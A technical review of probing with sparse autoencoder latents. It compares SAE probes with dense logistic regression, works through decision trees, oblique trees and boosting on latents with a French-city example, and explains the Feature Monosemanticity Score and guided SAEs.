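*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by lead authors Subhash and Josh, reports that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they compared the best test scores. Once they had to choose a method using validation data, they couldn't reliably tell which would win, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

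| Condition | Range tested | SAE probes' effect or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 training texts, balanced classes | slight decrease in average AUC |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Changed inputs | 8 datasets with altered test texts | often worse than dense logistic regression |

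In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the quiver doesn't work. Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared one SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression.

Under standard conditions, an SAE probe was chosen on validation score for 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing it didn't improve performance on average. In the difficult conditions, SAE probes were chosen for up to 40 datasets. With very few training texts, this was partly because several methods often had perfect validation scores, and ties went to the SAE probe. The number of times a method is chosen is therefore poor evidence of its value.

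The quiver could be a little unfair to SAEs, since adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that one scores well on the validation data by luck. But dense probes also scored higher on average when compared directly with SAE probes, without the quiver. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again didn't improve results under standard conditions, with little data, with unbalanced classes or with wrong labels, although they did well on a few individual datasets.

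Part of the explanation is that an SAE reconstructs the activation vector imperfectly, so its latents leave out some of the information that a dense probe can use. A shortlist of 16 or 128 latents leaves out more. The experiment tested whether using meaningful units could make up for that loss, and found that on average, with these SAEs, it did not.

### An earlier positive result and its baseline

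Bricken and colleagues had reported more favourable results for latents in their study of prompts about bioweapons. They fitted logistic regression to the latents with an L1 penalty and to the raw activations with a squared penalty. With maximum pooling, the latents did about as well as the raw activations on synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On prompts written by people, the raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet.

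Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the bioweapons task may belong to the small share of tasks on which latents win, though they couldn't check this because they had no access to the data. Second, the baseline may have been weakened by how it was pooled. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each raw entry over the tokens, just as they did for the latents. This makes sense for a latent, because a high value means that its pattern is present. But a raw entry mixes many properties, and combining maxima from different tokens gives a vector that the model never produced. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dense probes worked poorly with this kind of pooling.

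They built a stronger dense probe that learns which tokens to use. It has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$, and scores a text with activation vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$ as

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}.$$

The vector $v$ measures how strongly each token indicates the concept, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. The shares $a_t$ add up to 1, so a single informative token can dominate the score even in a long text. The comparisons with pooling used 60 randomly chosen datasets and SAE probes with $k = 128$.

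| SAE probe | Dense probe | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---:|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| maximum over tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | last token or attention, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The SAE probes' win rate fell by more than half, to 8.7%, once the dense probes could also use every token. That comparison wasn't quite even, because the dense probe learned how to combine tokens while the SAE probe used a fixed rule. Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention-based pooling for latents as well, which might raise the SAE probes' win rate.

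Bricken and colleagues also found a way to recover information that the SAE loses. They trained a separate logistic regression on the reconstruction error $r = x - \hat{x}$, which is the part of the activation vector that the latents don't explain. They then added its predicted probability for each text to the list of latents before fitting the usual L1 regression. Where latents alone did worse than raw activations, adding this probability made the two perform equally well.

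This makes the rule harder to interpret, because one of its inputs is now the output of a dense classifier. A large weight on that input means that much of the evidence is something the latents don't describe. The probabilities should come from a classifier that was not trained on the text used to fit the rule. Otherwise they will look too reliable during fitting and receive too much weight.

A probe on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as one on the latents or the raw activations, which is surprising if the SAE has extracted the concept. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate this but suggest that shrinkage could be responsible. The L1 penalty in SAE training makes activations too small. If the reconstruction contains only 80% of a latent's true contribution, for example, the other 20% stays in the error and points in the same direction. If shrinkage is the cause, a probe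 could do well on the error even though the SAE had extracted the concept.

### Newer SAEs

Improvements in SAE training have so far had little effect on how well weighted sets perform. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested six SAE designs and a new method on the same 113 tasks, using two very small language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. The new method has no encoder and instead finds each input's activations by solving an optimisation problem, which makes its latents much more consistent between training runs. Across all seven methods, the average AUC was between 0.67 and 0.75 with the best single latent and between 0.74 and 0.80 with five. The new method was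 within about 0.02 of the best in every case, so its more consistent latents did not make better detectors. The paper reports no dense probe alongside these figures, so they show the benefit of extra latents but not whether SAEs have caught up with dense probes.

Their image experiments include an extreme case of a concept spread over several latents. One SAE design's average score, measured as the area under the precision–recall curve, rose from 0.24 with a single latent to 0.50 with five, while most of the other designs gained less than 0.1. Testing only single latents would have made that SAE look far worse than the rest.

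Delisle and Tan changed the training data instead. They removed the direction that dominates the activations of many models, trained an SAE on what remained, and added the direction back afterwards. This reduced the reconstruction error on the rest of the activation vector by up to 34%. They then fitted logistic regressions on the 20 latents with the highest mutual information, for two sentiment tasks, a news-topic task and an emotion task. In every model, the average accuracy over the four tasks changed by less than one percentage point, with individual results ranging from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better. As in the comparison of designs, more accurate reconstruction did not clearly improve classification.

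### Known and unknown concepts

A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh argues that even a perfect SAE might lose these comparisons, for several reasons. The experiments use the same layer for every task, but the model may represent some concepts clearly only at another layer, or at none. When a concept isn't represented clearly, a dense probe can still combine many weak clues, whereas a k-sparse probe is limited to $k$ of them. Some concepts may also consist of so many simple parts that no short list of latents would be enough. Someone who replied agrees that the fixed layer somewhat favours dense probes, but doubts that it makes a big difference.

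If the objection is right, the results are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's own units. They still matter to someone who needs a detector, because that person needs correct labels, whatever units the model uses.

Peng and colleagues go further and argue that classification is the wrong test. They point out that in the negative results, the researcher names a concept in advance and asks the SAE to detect it or to steer the model with it, whereas in the positive results, the researcher uses the method to discover the concept. In one of their two examples, Movva and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis that headlines with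 that property receive more engagement. In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", they found active units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it", which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line. Interventions on the model supported this.

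"Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who knows what surprise is but didn't know that it predicts clicks on headlines.

The headline study is good evidence for the argument because it included competing methods. Its hypotheses were statistically significant more often and rated more helpful than those from topic models, from prompting a language model, or from the same procedure without an SAE. The study also uses a weighted set for a different purpose. It selects latents that predict engagement in the same way as one would select latents that predict "French city", but the researcher wants the list of latents instead of the classifier.

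The general claim has weaker support. Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the results were known, and Movva, a lead author of their position paper, helped produce one of its two main examples. They also acknowledge some good results with known concepts and say they don't mean to rule out SAEs for such tasks. A stricter test would give an SAE and a strong alternative the same discovery task. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this when they looked for flaws in their datasets. They first found the flaws using SAE latents, but later found the same ones with ordinary dense probes by looking at the examples and tokens that the probes scored most highly.

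Even so, Subhash and Josh say that the SAE made the work much easier, because tools for browsing latents and their descriptions already existed. They also expect the dense method to fail when a flaw is only the second or third strongest signal in the data. A dense probe combines all the signals into one direction, while a list of latents can show them separately. On this evidence, SAEs have an advantage in discovery, but part of that advantage is convenience.

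Peng and colleagues argue that discovery can also work with unreliable latents. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers. The researcher can then label the headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses half the protest headlines would be a poor detector but could still suggest the right hypothesis. Direct testing is a good way to deal with false or badly described discoveries, but it doesn't help with concepts for which the SAE has no useful latent. If no latent responds to sarcasm, the search won't identify sarcasm as a possible reason for engagement, and labelling the headlines for the concepts it did find won't reveal the omission.

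## Representing a concept with a shallow decision tree

A shallow decision tree can use the same shortlist and pooled activations as a weighted set, but it is easier to read. To explain a decision, a person follows one path of two or three threshold tests instead of adding up the contributions of many latents. (The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues is not a tree in this sense, because it does not classify texts.)

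### Growing the tree

CART, the standard algorithm, grows a tree from the top down. It starts with all the training texts in one group, tries every shortlisted latent with every useful threshold, and keeps the test that best separates positives from negatives. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. A group that it doesn't divide further is a leaf. A new text that reaches a leaf gets the majority label of the training texts there.

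To compare tests, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is Gini impurity. If a share $p$ of the group is positive, its impurity is

$$G = 2p(1-p).$$

This is the chance that two texts drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the texts have the same label and 0.5 when half are positive. A test that divides $n$ texts into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ gets the weighted average

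$$\frac{n_1}{n}\,G_1+\frac{n_2}{n}\,G_2,$$

and the test with the lowest average wins.

In the French-city example, the 200 texts start with an impurity of 0.5. The Paris latent fires on 40 positives and 2 negatives, a group with an impurity of 0.09. It doesn't fire on the other 60 positives and 98 negatives, a group with an impurity of 0.47. The weighted average of the two impurities is 0.39, which is lower than the France latent's 0.49 and the cities latent's 0.50, so the tree's first test, or root, is whether the Paris latent fires.

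The 42 texts that pass this test need no further tests, because neither of the other latents fires on any of them. For the other 158, splitting on the France latent gives a weighted impurity of 0.37 and splitting on the cities latent gives 0.39, so the tree tests the France latent next. It then tests the cities latent on the 90 texts where the France latent fires. The tree performs as follows with each added level.

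| Depth | Test added | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Paris | 69% | 95% | 40% |
| 2 | France | 76% | 70% | 92% |
| 3 | cities | 91.5% | 95% | 88% |

The finished tree accepts a text if the Paris latent fires, and otherwise only if the France and cities latents both fire. It gives every text the same label as the weighted set with weights of 2, 1 and 1, so the tree is easier to read here but no more accurate. It also ranks texts less finely. All the texts in a leaf get the same score, whereas a weighted set that uses activation strengths can rank them further. (Researchers also use small trees to score how monosemantic a latent is.)

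If the tree uses activation strengths, the search must also choose thresholds. One threshold between each pair of neighbouring activation values is enough to produce every possible split, so a latent that fires on 42 texts needs at most 42 thresholds. Rescaling a latent moves its thresholds but doesn't change the splits, so the builder doesn't need to standardise the activations.

The threshold with the lowest impurity isn't always the most accurate. In the earlier example, raising the Paris threshold from 0 to 1.2 removed two false positives but lost three true positives. This added one error overall, but the weighted impurity fell slightly, from 0.391 to 0.387, because the accepted group then contained only true positives.

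Picking the best test at each step can also make the tree deeper than necessary. Suppose the root tests the France latent instead. If it fires, the tree tests the cities latent, and if it doesn't, the tree tests the Paris latent. This tree also reaches 91.5% accuracy, but at depth two. The step-by-step search misses it because the France latent looks almost useless as a first test.

For a short list of latents, an exhaustive search can find the best tree of depth two. Once the root is fixed, the best test for each branch doesn't depend on the other branch, so the two can be chosen separately. With 300 latents and tests of whether a latent fires, there are 300 possible roots and 600 branch tests for each root (300 per branch), or 180,000 branch tests in total.

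### Stopping and pruning

Without a limit, the algorithm keeps dividing groups until every leaf is pure or no test can divide it. Many of the last tests will then separate a few texts by chance. To prevent this, the builder can limit the tree's depth, require a minimum number of training texts in each leaf, or require a minimum improvement from each test.

Requiring a minimum improvement from each test can stop the tree's growth too early. Labelling all 200 texts positive makes 100 errors. Adding the Paris test reduces this to 62, then the France test to 48 and the cities test to 17. If the builder required every test to remove at least 20 errors, growth would stop after the Paris test, because the France test removes only 14, and the tree would never reach the cities test, which removes 31.

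Pruning avoids this by growing a large tree first and then cutting it back. The most common version chooses the subtree that minimises

$$\text{errors}+\alpha\times\text{leaves},$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of errors that an extra leaf has to prevent. With $\alpha = 20$, the tree with all three tests has a cost of $17 + 4\times 20 = 97$, and the Paris test alone has a cost of $62 + 2\times 20 = 102$. Pruning therefore keeps all three tests, because the France and cities tests together remove 45 errors for two extra leaves.

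Without limits, the algorithm would also have used the cities latent to divide the 68 texts on which neither the Paris nor the France latent fires. This split lowers the impurity a little, but both new leaves have a negative majority, so no predicted label changes. Pruning merges the two leaves again for any $\alpha$ above zero. The builder chooses both $\alpha$ and the maximum depth using the validation set.

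### What each form can express

A single latent with one threshold can't express any of the rules in this table. Weighted sets and trees can each express most of them, but with different drawbacks.

| Rule | Weighted set | Smallest tree |
|---|---|---|
| either of two latents fires | yes | depth 2, 3 leaves |
| both of two latents fire | yes | depth 2, 3 leaves |
| one latent fires and another does not | yes | depth 2, 3 leaves |
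| exactly one of two latents fires | no | depth 2, 4 leaves |
| one latent fires at intermediate strength | no | depth 2, 3 leaves |
| at least three of five latents fire | yes | depth 5, 20 leaves |

A shallow tree can represent a concept that applies when exactly one of two latents fires. For example, suppose one latent fires on statements by the government and another on statements by the opposition. To detect articles that quote only one side of a dispute between them, the tree tests the government latent first and then the opposition latent in both branches. It accepts the text if exactly one of the two fires.

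No weighted sum can pick out exactly the one-sided articles. Each latent counts as 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not, the sum has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $b$, and an article is accepted if the sum is positive. Accepting both kinds of one-sided article requires $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Rejecting articles with neither side or both sides requires $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, which contradicts the first result. A weighted sum can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, which is 75% accuracy if the cases are equally common.

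An algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time may not find the right tree. If the four combinations of the two latents are equally common, half the articles are positive whether or not the government latent fires, and the same is true of the opposition latent, so neither test reduces the impurity at the root. An algorithm that requires an improvement stops there, and one that doesn't will probably start with an irrelevant latent that separates the training texts slightly by chance. Trying every tree of depth two solves the problem. A weighted set can also represent the concept if it has a third input that is 1 when both latents fire and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 then give a total of 1 for one-sided articles and 0 for all others.

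A tree can also test the same latent twice to pick out intermediate strengths. In the earlier temperature example, the tests "above 0.5" and "above 1.5" on a single latent would isolate "lukewarm".

Trees do badly when a concept depends on the total amount of evidence. Suppose five latents each respond to one typical sign of a phishing email: urgency, a link, a request for a password, a threat or a prize. If an email counts as phishing when at least three of them fire, a weighted set needs only five weights of 1 and $b = -2.5$. A tree has to keep testing until three latents have fired or three have failed to fire. This can happen in 20 ways, so the tree needs 20 leaves and 19 tests. If all 32 combinations of the five latents are equally common, the best tree of depth three classifies only 81% of them correctly.

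### Trees in a study of harmful prompts

Bricken and colleagues fitted decision trees as well as logistic regressions in their study of harmful prompts. They chose a depth of five after comparing several depths on held-out synthetic prompts. The trees had lower AUCs than the logistic regressions, but trees on latents did better than trees on raw activations.

Bricken and colleagues say trees should do better on latents if latents are monosemantic and generalise well. Trees benefit from this more directly than logistic regression does, because each test in a tree uses a single entry, and a single entry of the raw activations mixes many properties. A logistic regression on raw activations can combine thousands of entries into one direction for the concept.

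They also show a simplified tree of depth two that uses three latents, each of which fires on a different sign of a dangerous request. All three thresholds are close to zero, so each test effectively checks whether the latent fired. They suggest using such a tree when ease of understanding matters more than performance. But the AUCs they report are for trees of depth five, which can contain up to 31 tests, so we can't tell from those figures how well the depth-two tree performs.

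The large comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because they included boosted trees among the dense probes but used only logistic regression on latents.

### A search over many small trees

Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features*, a 2024 notebook, provides code for building trees from latents. The trees use latents from Llama 3 8B to separate good news for investors from bad in short financial texts. The code shortlists latents by comparing 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and reranks them using the search terms "bull market" and "bear market", which gives 85 candidates. It then collects activations for 150 positive and 150 negative texts, leaving out neutral news.

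The code fits a tree to each latent, each pair of latents and each group of three, with a maximum depth of one, two and three respectively. It uses half of the 300 texts for training and half for testing, and each leaf must contain at least seven training texts. For each group size, the code keeps the tree with the highest F1. The test half contains 72 positives and 78 negatives, and the last two columns of this table are calculated from the published scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the tree classifies correctly.

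| Latents | Combinations tried | Best F1 | Balanced accuracy | Positives correct (of 72) | Negatives correct (of 78) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85 | 0.686 | 0.583 | 71 | 14 |
| 2 | 3,570 | 0.717 | 0.704 | 57 | 48 |
| 3 | 98,770 | 0.727 | 0.688 | 64 | 38 |

The trees' F1 rises with each added latent. But the one-latent tree labels almost every text as good news, and labeling all 150 texts that way would already give an F1 of 0.65. The three-latent tree has a higher F1 than the two-latent tree because it finds seven more positives, but it also gets ten more negatives wrong, so its accuracy is lower, at 68% compared with 70%.

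All of these scores are probably too high, because the code uses the same texts to choose the best tree and to report its score. If 98,770 classifiers guessed independently at random on 150 texts, the best would be expected to get about 68% right, the same as the three-latent tree. Luck would probably raise the notebook's best score by less, because its trees all draw on the same 85 latents and so are not independent. Still, the three-latent result is weak evidence that the tree would work on new texts.

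The shortlist has problems too. The 100 texts from each class used to make it are among the 150 that the code later classifies, so some of them ended up in the test half. During shortlisting, each text was followed by the correct answer, "good" or "bad", so some of the 85 latents may respond to the answer instead of the news.

The best latents also change with the size of the tree. The best single latent is described as being about ending relationships, employment or accounts. The best pair excludes it and consists of latents for business deals and for evaluative language. The best group of three includes it again, along with latents for currency symbols and for suppressed negative emotions. Goodfire looked more closely at the currency latent and found that it seems to respond to precise numbers. It may help to identify good news in this collection, but precise numbers are also common in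 bad news.

A sound version of this search would use the training texts to make the shortlist and fit the trees, the validation texts to choose the latents and the depth, and the test texts only to score the chosen tree.

With only 300 texts, it would also help to try fewer trees. The builder could grow one tree on all 85 latents and let the algorithm choose which to use. The advantage of searching over pairs is that it can find two latents that are useful only together, but with thousands of pairs to compare, the validation set has to be large enough to distinguish a good pair from one that scores well by chance.

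### Trees that change with the training texts

A small change in the training texts can produce a different tree. In the French-city example, the second test uses the France latent because its weighted impurity is 0.37, slightly lower than the cities latent's 0.39. If the builder repeatedly drew 200 texts at random from the original 200, with replacement, the second test would use the cities latent instead in roughly a quarter of the samples. The root would almost never change, because the Paris latent has a much lower impurity there than any other latent.

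Here, switching the order of the France and cities tests doesn't change any label, because the tree still accepts a text if the Paris latent fires or if both other latents fire. But someone who read the order of the tests as a ranking of importance would rank the latents differently depending on the draw. Other changes do affect the labels. If the algorithm picks a different latent at the root, it divides the texts into different groups, and every test below can change.

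Near-copies of a latent make trees unstable, just as they make the weights of a weighted set unstable. The tree will usually use one copy and leave out the other, which may be just as informative. To check for instability, the builder can regrow the tree on 100 resampled training sets, record how often each latent appears, and count how many validation texts change label. If few labels change, the tree may still be a good detector, even though its structure is only one of several possible explanations.

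### Latents that stop firing when concepts combine

A tree that requires the France and cities latents to fire together assumes that each still fires when the other concept is present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested an assumption of this kind in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They put a noun into the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should also fire on it in "yellow shovel".

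Across 200 such sequences, typically 20–60% of the latents active on the noun alone stopped firing after the adjectives were added. The share rose with each adjective and was often higher in later layers. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar trends in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had fired at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. At the layer where they stopped firing, most of these had scores on the noun that were near zero rather than strongly negative, so the model didn't seem to be suppressing them.

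Feature absorption could explain some of the losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar trends. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between overlapping directions is unlikely to account for losses this large. In an artificial setting, sufficiently wide SAEs largely kept the original latents active when two properties were combined, so the problem isn't inevitable. A Top-K SAE can't avoid it completely, though, because any newly active latent has to replace another.

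Bolik and colleagues' result suggests that trees could be fragile, although they didn't build classifiers. If each latent independently fails to fire on 30% of the texts where it should, a tree that requires two latents to fire would miss 51% of those texts. A weighted set that requires at least three of five latents would miss only 16%. Real failures are probably not independent. A tree could also use five latents, but it would need 20 leaves to apply the same rule.

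Pooling should reduce the problem for whole texts. Bolik and colleagues measured activations on a single noun, whereas an article about Lyon may mention France a dozen times, and with maximum pooling the France latent has to fire on only one of them. The risk is greater for short texts and for concepts that apply to single words. The experiment covers only adjectives, so the losses could differ for paraphrases or longer descriptions. A builder can test a tree by adding details to positive texts that don't change whether the concept applies, then counting how many texts end up in a different leaf.

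### Tests on weighted sums

A tree can test a weighted sum of several latents instead of one latent at a time. Researchers call this an oblique tree, or a sparse oblique tree if most of the weights are zero. An oblique tree with a single test is a weighted set. With two tests on the same sum, an oblique tree can pick out "exactly one of two latents" by requiring the sum to be above 0.5 but not above 1.5. An oblique tree needs only one test for "at least three of five".

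Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, used such trees to imitate the final layers of VGG16, an image network. They argue that trees with one feature per test are easy to read only when small, and that small ones are usually too inaccurate for inputs such as a network's neurons. On a task with 16 classes of image, their sparse oblique tree had a test error of 7.90%, compared with 6.79% for the network. It had 39 nodes (tests and leaves) and used 1,366 of the 8,192 neurons. A smaller tree, with one leaf per class, used 408 neurons and had an error of 9.56%.

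The smaller tree also showed how the classes were related. It put container ships and speedboats in the same branch as killer whales and coral reefs, apparently because of the sea around them. Goldfish were in a separate branch, and Hada and colleagues note that the goldfish in the training images were in bowls. This suggests that the network relied partly on backgrounds, so it might misclassify an animal in an unusual place.

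Training an oblique tree is harder because there are infinitely many weighted sums to try. Hada and colleagues used an algorithm called Tree Alternating Optimization, which starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights. It improves one test at a time while keeping the others fixed, working from the bottom of the tree to the top, and repeats this until the tree stops improving. To improve a test, it finds which branch would give the better answer for each training example that reaches the test, then fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict that branch. If the penalty sets all of a test's weights to zero, every example goes the same way, so the algorithm can remove the test.

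Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, changed the penalty to control where the tree uses many neurons. For test $i$, which $n_i$ training examples reach, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,n_i^{\alpha}\,\lVert w_i\rVert_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting unrelated to the pruning constant. With $\alpha = 0$, the total loss at the root is much larger than the penalty because so many examples pass through it, so the root keeps many neurons. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty grows with the number of examples, and all tests face the same penalty per example.

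They compared tree types on ten kinds of clothing image, using 400 neurons from a small network.

| Tree | Test error | Size |
|---|---:|---|
| CART, one neuron per test | 23.4% | 5,567 nodes, depth 31 |
| Tree Alternating Optimization, one neuron per test | 21.8% | 4,400 nodes |
| Tree Alternating Optimization, weighted tests | 11.7% | 12 leaves, maximum depth 5 |

The better training algorithm alone reduced the error by less than two percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the weighted tests. The network's final layers had an error only about one percentage point lower than the best tree's.

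Although the tree is small, each of its tests is a weighted sum of 32 to 219 neurons, and a person can't easily tell what a sum of 219 neurons is testing for. Tests built from SAE latents might be easier to read, since a single latent is more likely to have a clear meaning, but neither study used an SAE. A builder who wants weighted tests and a readable tree could limit each test to two or three latents and check on the validation set how much this reduces accuracy.

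### Forests and boosting

Combining many trees usually makes the predictions more accurate and more stable. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the training texts, chooses each test from a random subset of latents, and combines the trees' predictions by majority vote. Boosting grows trees in sequence, with each one trained to correct the errors that remain. Both methods lose the main advantage of a single tree, which is that one path explains each decision.

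Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report on work with the Japanese technology company, compares methods for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages. The team tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on each token's activations from Llama 3.1 8B. A random forest did best on the SAE latents, and XGBoost did best on the raw activations. Goodfire gives no scores for the other methods, so we don't know how much better the forest did than logistic regression.

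The team also trained a random forest on the raw activations for comparison. The forest on latents had better recall on real messages after training only on synthetic ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that trees work better on latents. Goodfire says it found the latents in the forest very interpretable in its first investigations, but it does not report those results.

More recently, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two classifiers for distinguishing AI-generated text from human writing. One was an L1-regularized logistic regression, and the other was XGBoost with 150 trees of depth six. Both used the maximum activations of latents from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, and in general they did about equally well. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly contribute separately, with few important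 interactions between them.

The main exception was a version of Gemma that they had first trained to detect AI text. A logistic regression on that model's latents did slightly worse than the model itself on some measures, and XGBoost closed most of the gap. Boosting also helped a lot when the inputs were linguistic measurements, such as the frequency of punctuation marks and parts of speech, instead of latents.

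Their training set for general text had about 610,000 documents, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why boosting added so little. Boosting also made the model much harder to read. They tuned the logistic regression so that a typical document would have 30 to 100 active latents with nonzero weights, few enough to list, while the boosted model could contain up to 9,450 tests.

Someone who wants a readable rule can still use boosted trees to check whether a shallow tree is likely to help, by fitting boosted trees and a weighted set to the same shortlist and comparing them on the validation set. If the boosted trees are clearly better, the concept may depend on interactions or on intermediate activation strengths, and a small tree might capture the most important ones. If the two perform equally well, a single shallow tree is unlikely to beat the weighted set, and someone would choose it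 because people can follow its decisions.

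## Measuring and increasing how far one latent captures a concept

A decision tree also shows how much of a concept a single latent captures. If the first test classifies most texts correctly and later tests add little, one latent captures most of the concept. If accuracy keeps rising as the tree grows, the SAE has spread the concept over several latents. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this comparison with the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). It also introduces an SAE training method that raises the score by assigning a latent to each labelled concept.

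### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

To calculate the score, the builder grows a decision tree on all the SAE's latents, choosing each test by Gini impurity. The accuracy of the root test alone, $a_0$, measures how well the best single latent detects the concept.

The builder then removes the root latent, grows a new tree from the remaining latents and records the accuracy of its root, $a_1$. If no other latent has any information about the concept, $a_1$ is 0.5 on balanced data. Repeating this until $p$ latents are gone gives $a_p$. The local part of the score is

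$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}}@p = 2\,(a_0 - a_p).$$

The factor of 2 makes the largest possible fall in accuracy, from 1 to 0.5, count as 1.

The global part compares the root test with larger and larger versions of the original tree. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the tree's accuracies as it grows, then

$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0).$$

This is 1 if the extra tests add nothing. The score for a concept is the average of the two parts, multiplied by the root accuracy:

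$$\mathrm{FMS}@p = a_0 \times \frac{\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}}@p + \mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}}}{2}.$$

For several concepts, the formula averages their scores.

In the French-city example, the root tests the Paris latent, with an accuracy of 0.69. Without the Paris latent, the best root is the France latent, with an accuracy of 0.57, so the local part is $2 \times (0.69 - 0.57) = 0.24$. The tree's accuracies at depths one, two and three are 0.69, 0.76 and 0.915. The gains over the root are 0, 0.07 and 0.225, which average 0.098, so the global part is about 0.90. The score is $0.69 \times (0.24 + 0.90)/2$, or about 0.39.

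The root accuracy caps the score. If the other latents have no information, the local part is $2a_0 - 1$ and the global part is 1, which gives a score of $a_0^2$. The Paris latent could therefore score at most 0.48, however little the France and cities latents added.

### Levels or latents

Härle and colleagues describe $c_i$ as the accuracy after adding further latents to the tree one at a time. The example code on the project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* instead adds one level at a time, fitting a new tree for each maximum depth and measuring its accuracy on test data. Both methods give the same result for the French-city tree, because each of its levels adds one latent. In general, the results can differ widely, because five levels can contain up to 31 latents.

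The code's stopping rule can also change the score. The code keeps increasing the maximum depth until accuracy reaches 99.9% or the depth equals the number of latents. Most trees stop growing long before that, and every further step repeats the final accuracy. Suppose the French-city SAE had 97 more latents that never fired. The code would then average over 100 depths, 98 of them with an accuracy of 0.915. The global part would fall from 0.90 to 0.78 and the score from 0.39 to 0.35, although the Paris latent had not changed. Scores from SAEs of different sizes are comparable only if the builder fixes the number of steps.

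### Giving a concept its own latent

Unlike an ordinary SAE, the guided SAE (G-SAE) of Härle and colleagues uses labels during training. It reserves one latent for each labelled concept and adds a second loss that pushes this latent towards 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log z_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-z_i)\big].$$

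Here $K$ is the number of labelled concepts, $y_i$ is the label for concept $i$, and $z_i$ is the activation of its reserved latent. The first term is the usual reconstruction error, relative to the size of the activation vector. The second is the cross-entropy loss from logistic regression. The other latents get no labels and only help with reconstruction.

To keep activations between 0 and 1, the encoder passes the highest scores through a sigmoid function. (The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. If the code sets the discarded scores to zero before this step, those latents end up at 0.5 instead of 0, so anyone reimplementing the method should check how the code treats them.)

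Training works token by token, so if only whole texts are labeled, every token gets its text's label. In a text about Marseille, even "the" would count as a positive example. Härle and colleagues expect such errors to average out, because words like "the" are equally common in positive and negative texts.

Without the reconstruction term and the selection of the highest scores, training a reserved latent would be logistic regression on the activation vector, so the latent is close to a dense probe built into an SAE. A dense probe is therefore the natural comparison for detection, but Härle and colleagues compare the guided SAE's detection only with that of ordinary SAEs.

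### Results for toxicity, style and private data

Härle and colleagues tested both kinds of SAE on Llama-3-8B with three datasets: toxic and non-toxic texts, lines by Shakespeare with modern versions, and text with word-level labels for 24 kinds of private information, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. The SAEs had 24,576 latents and used activations from after the model's 3rd block for Shakespeare and its 11th for the other two datasets. The table gives the scores for $p = 1$.

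| Concept | SAE | Root accuracy | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
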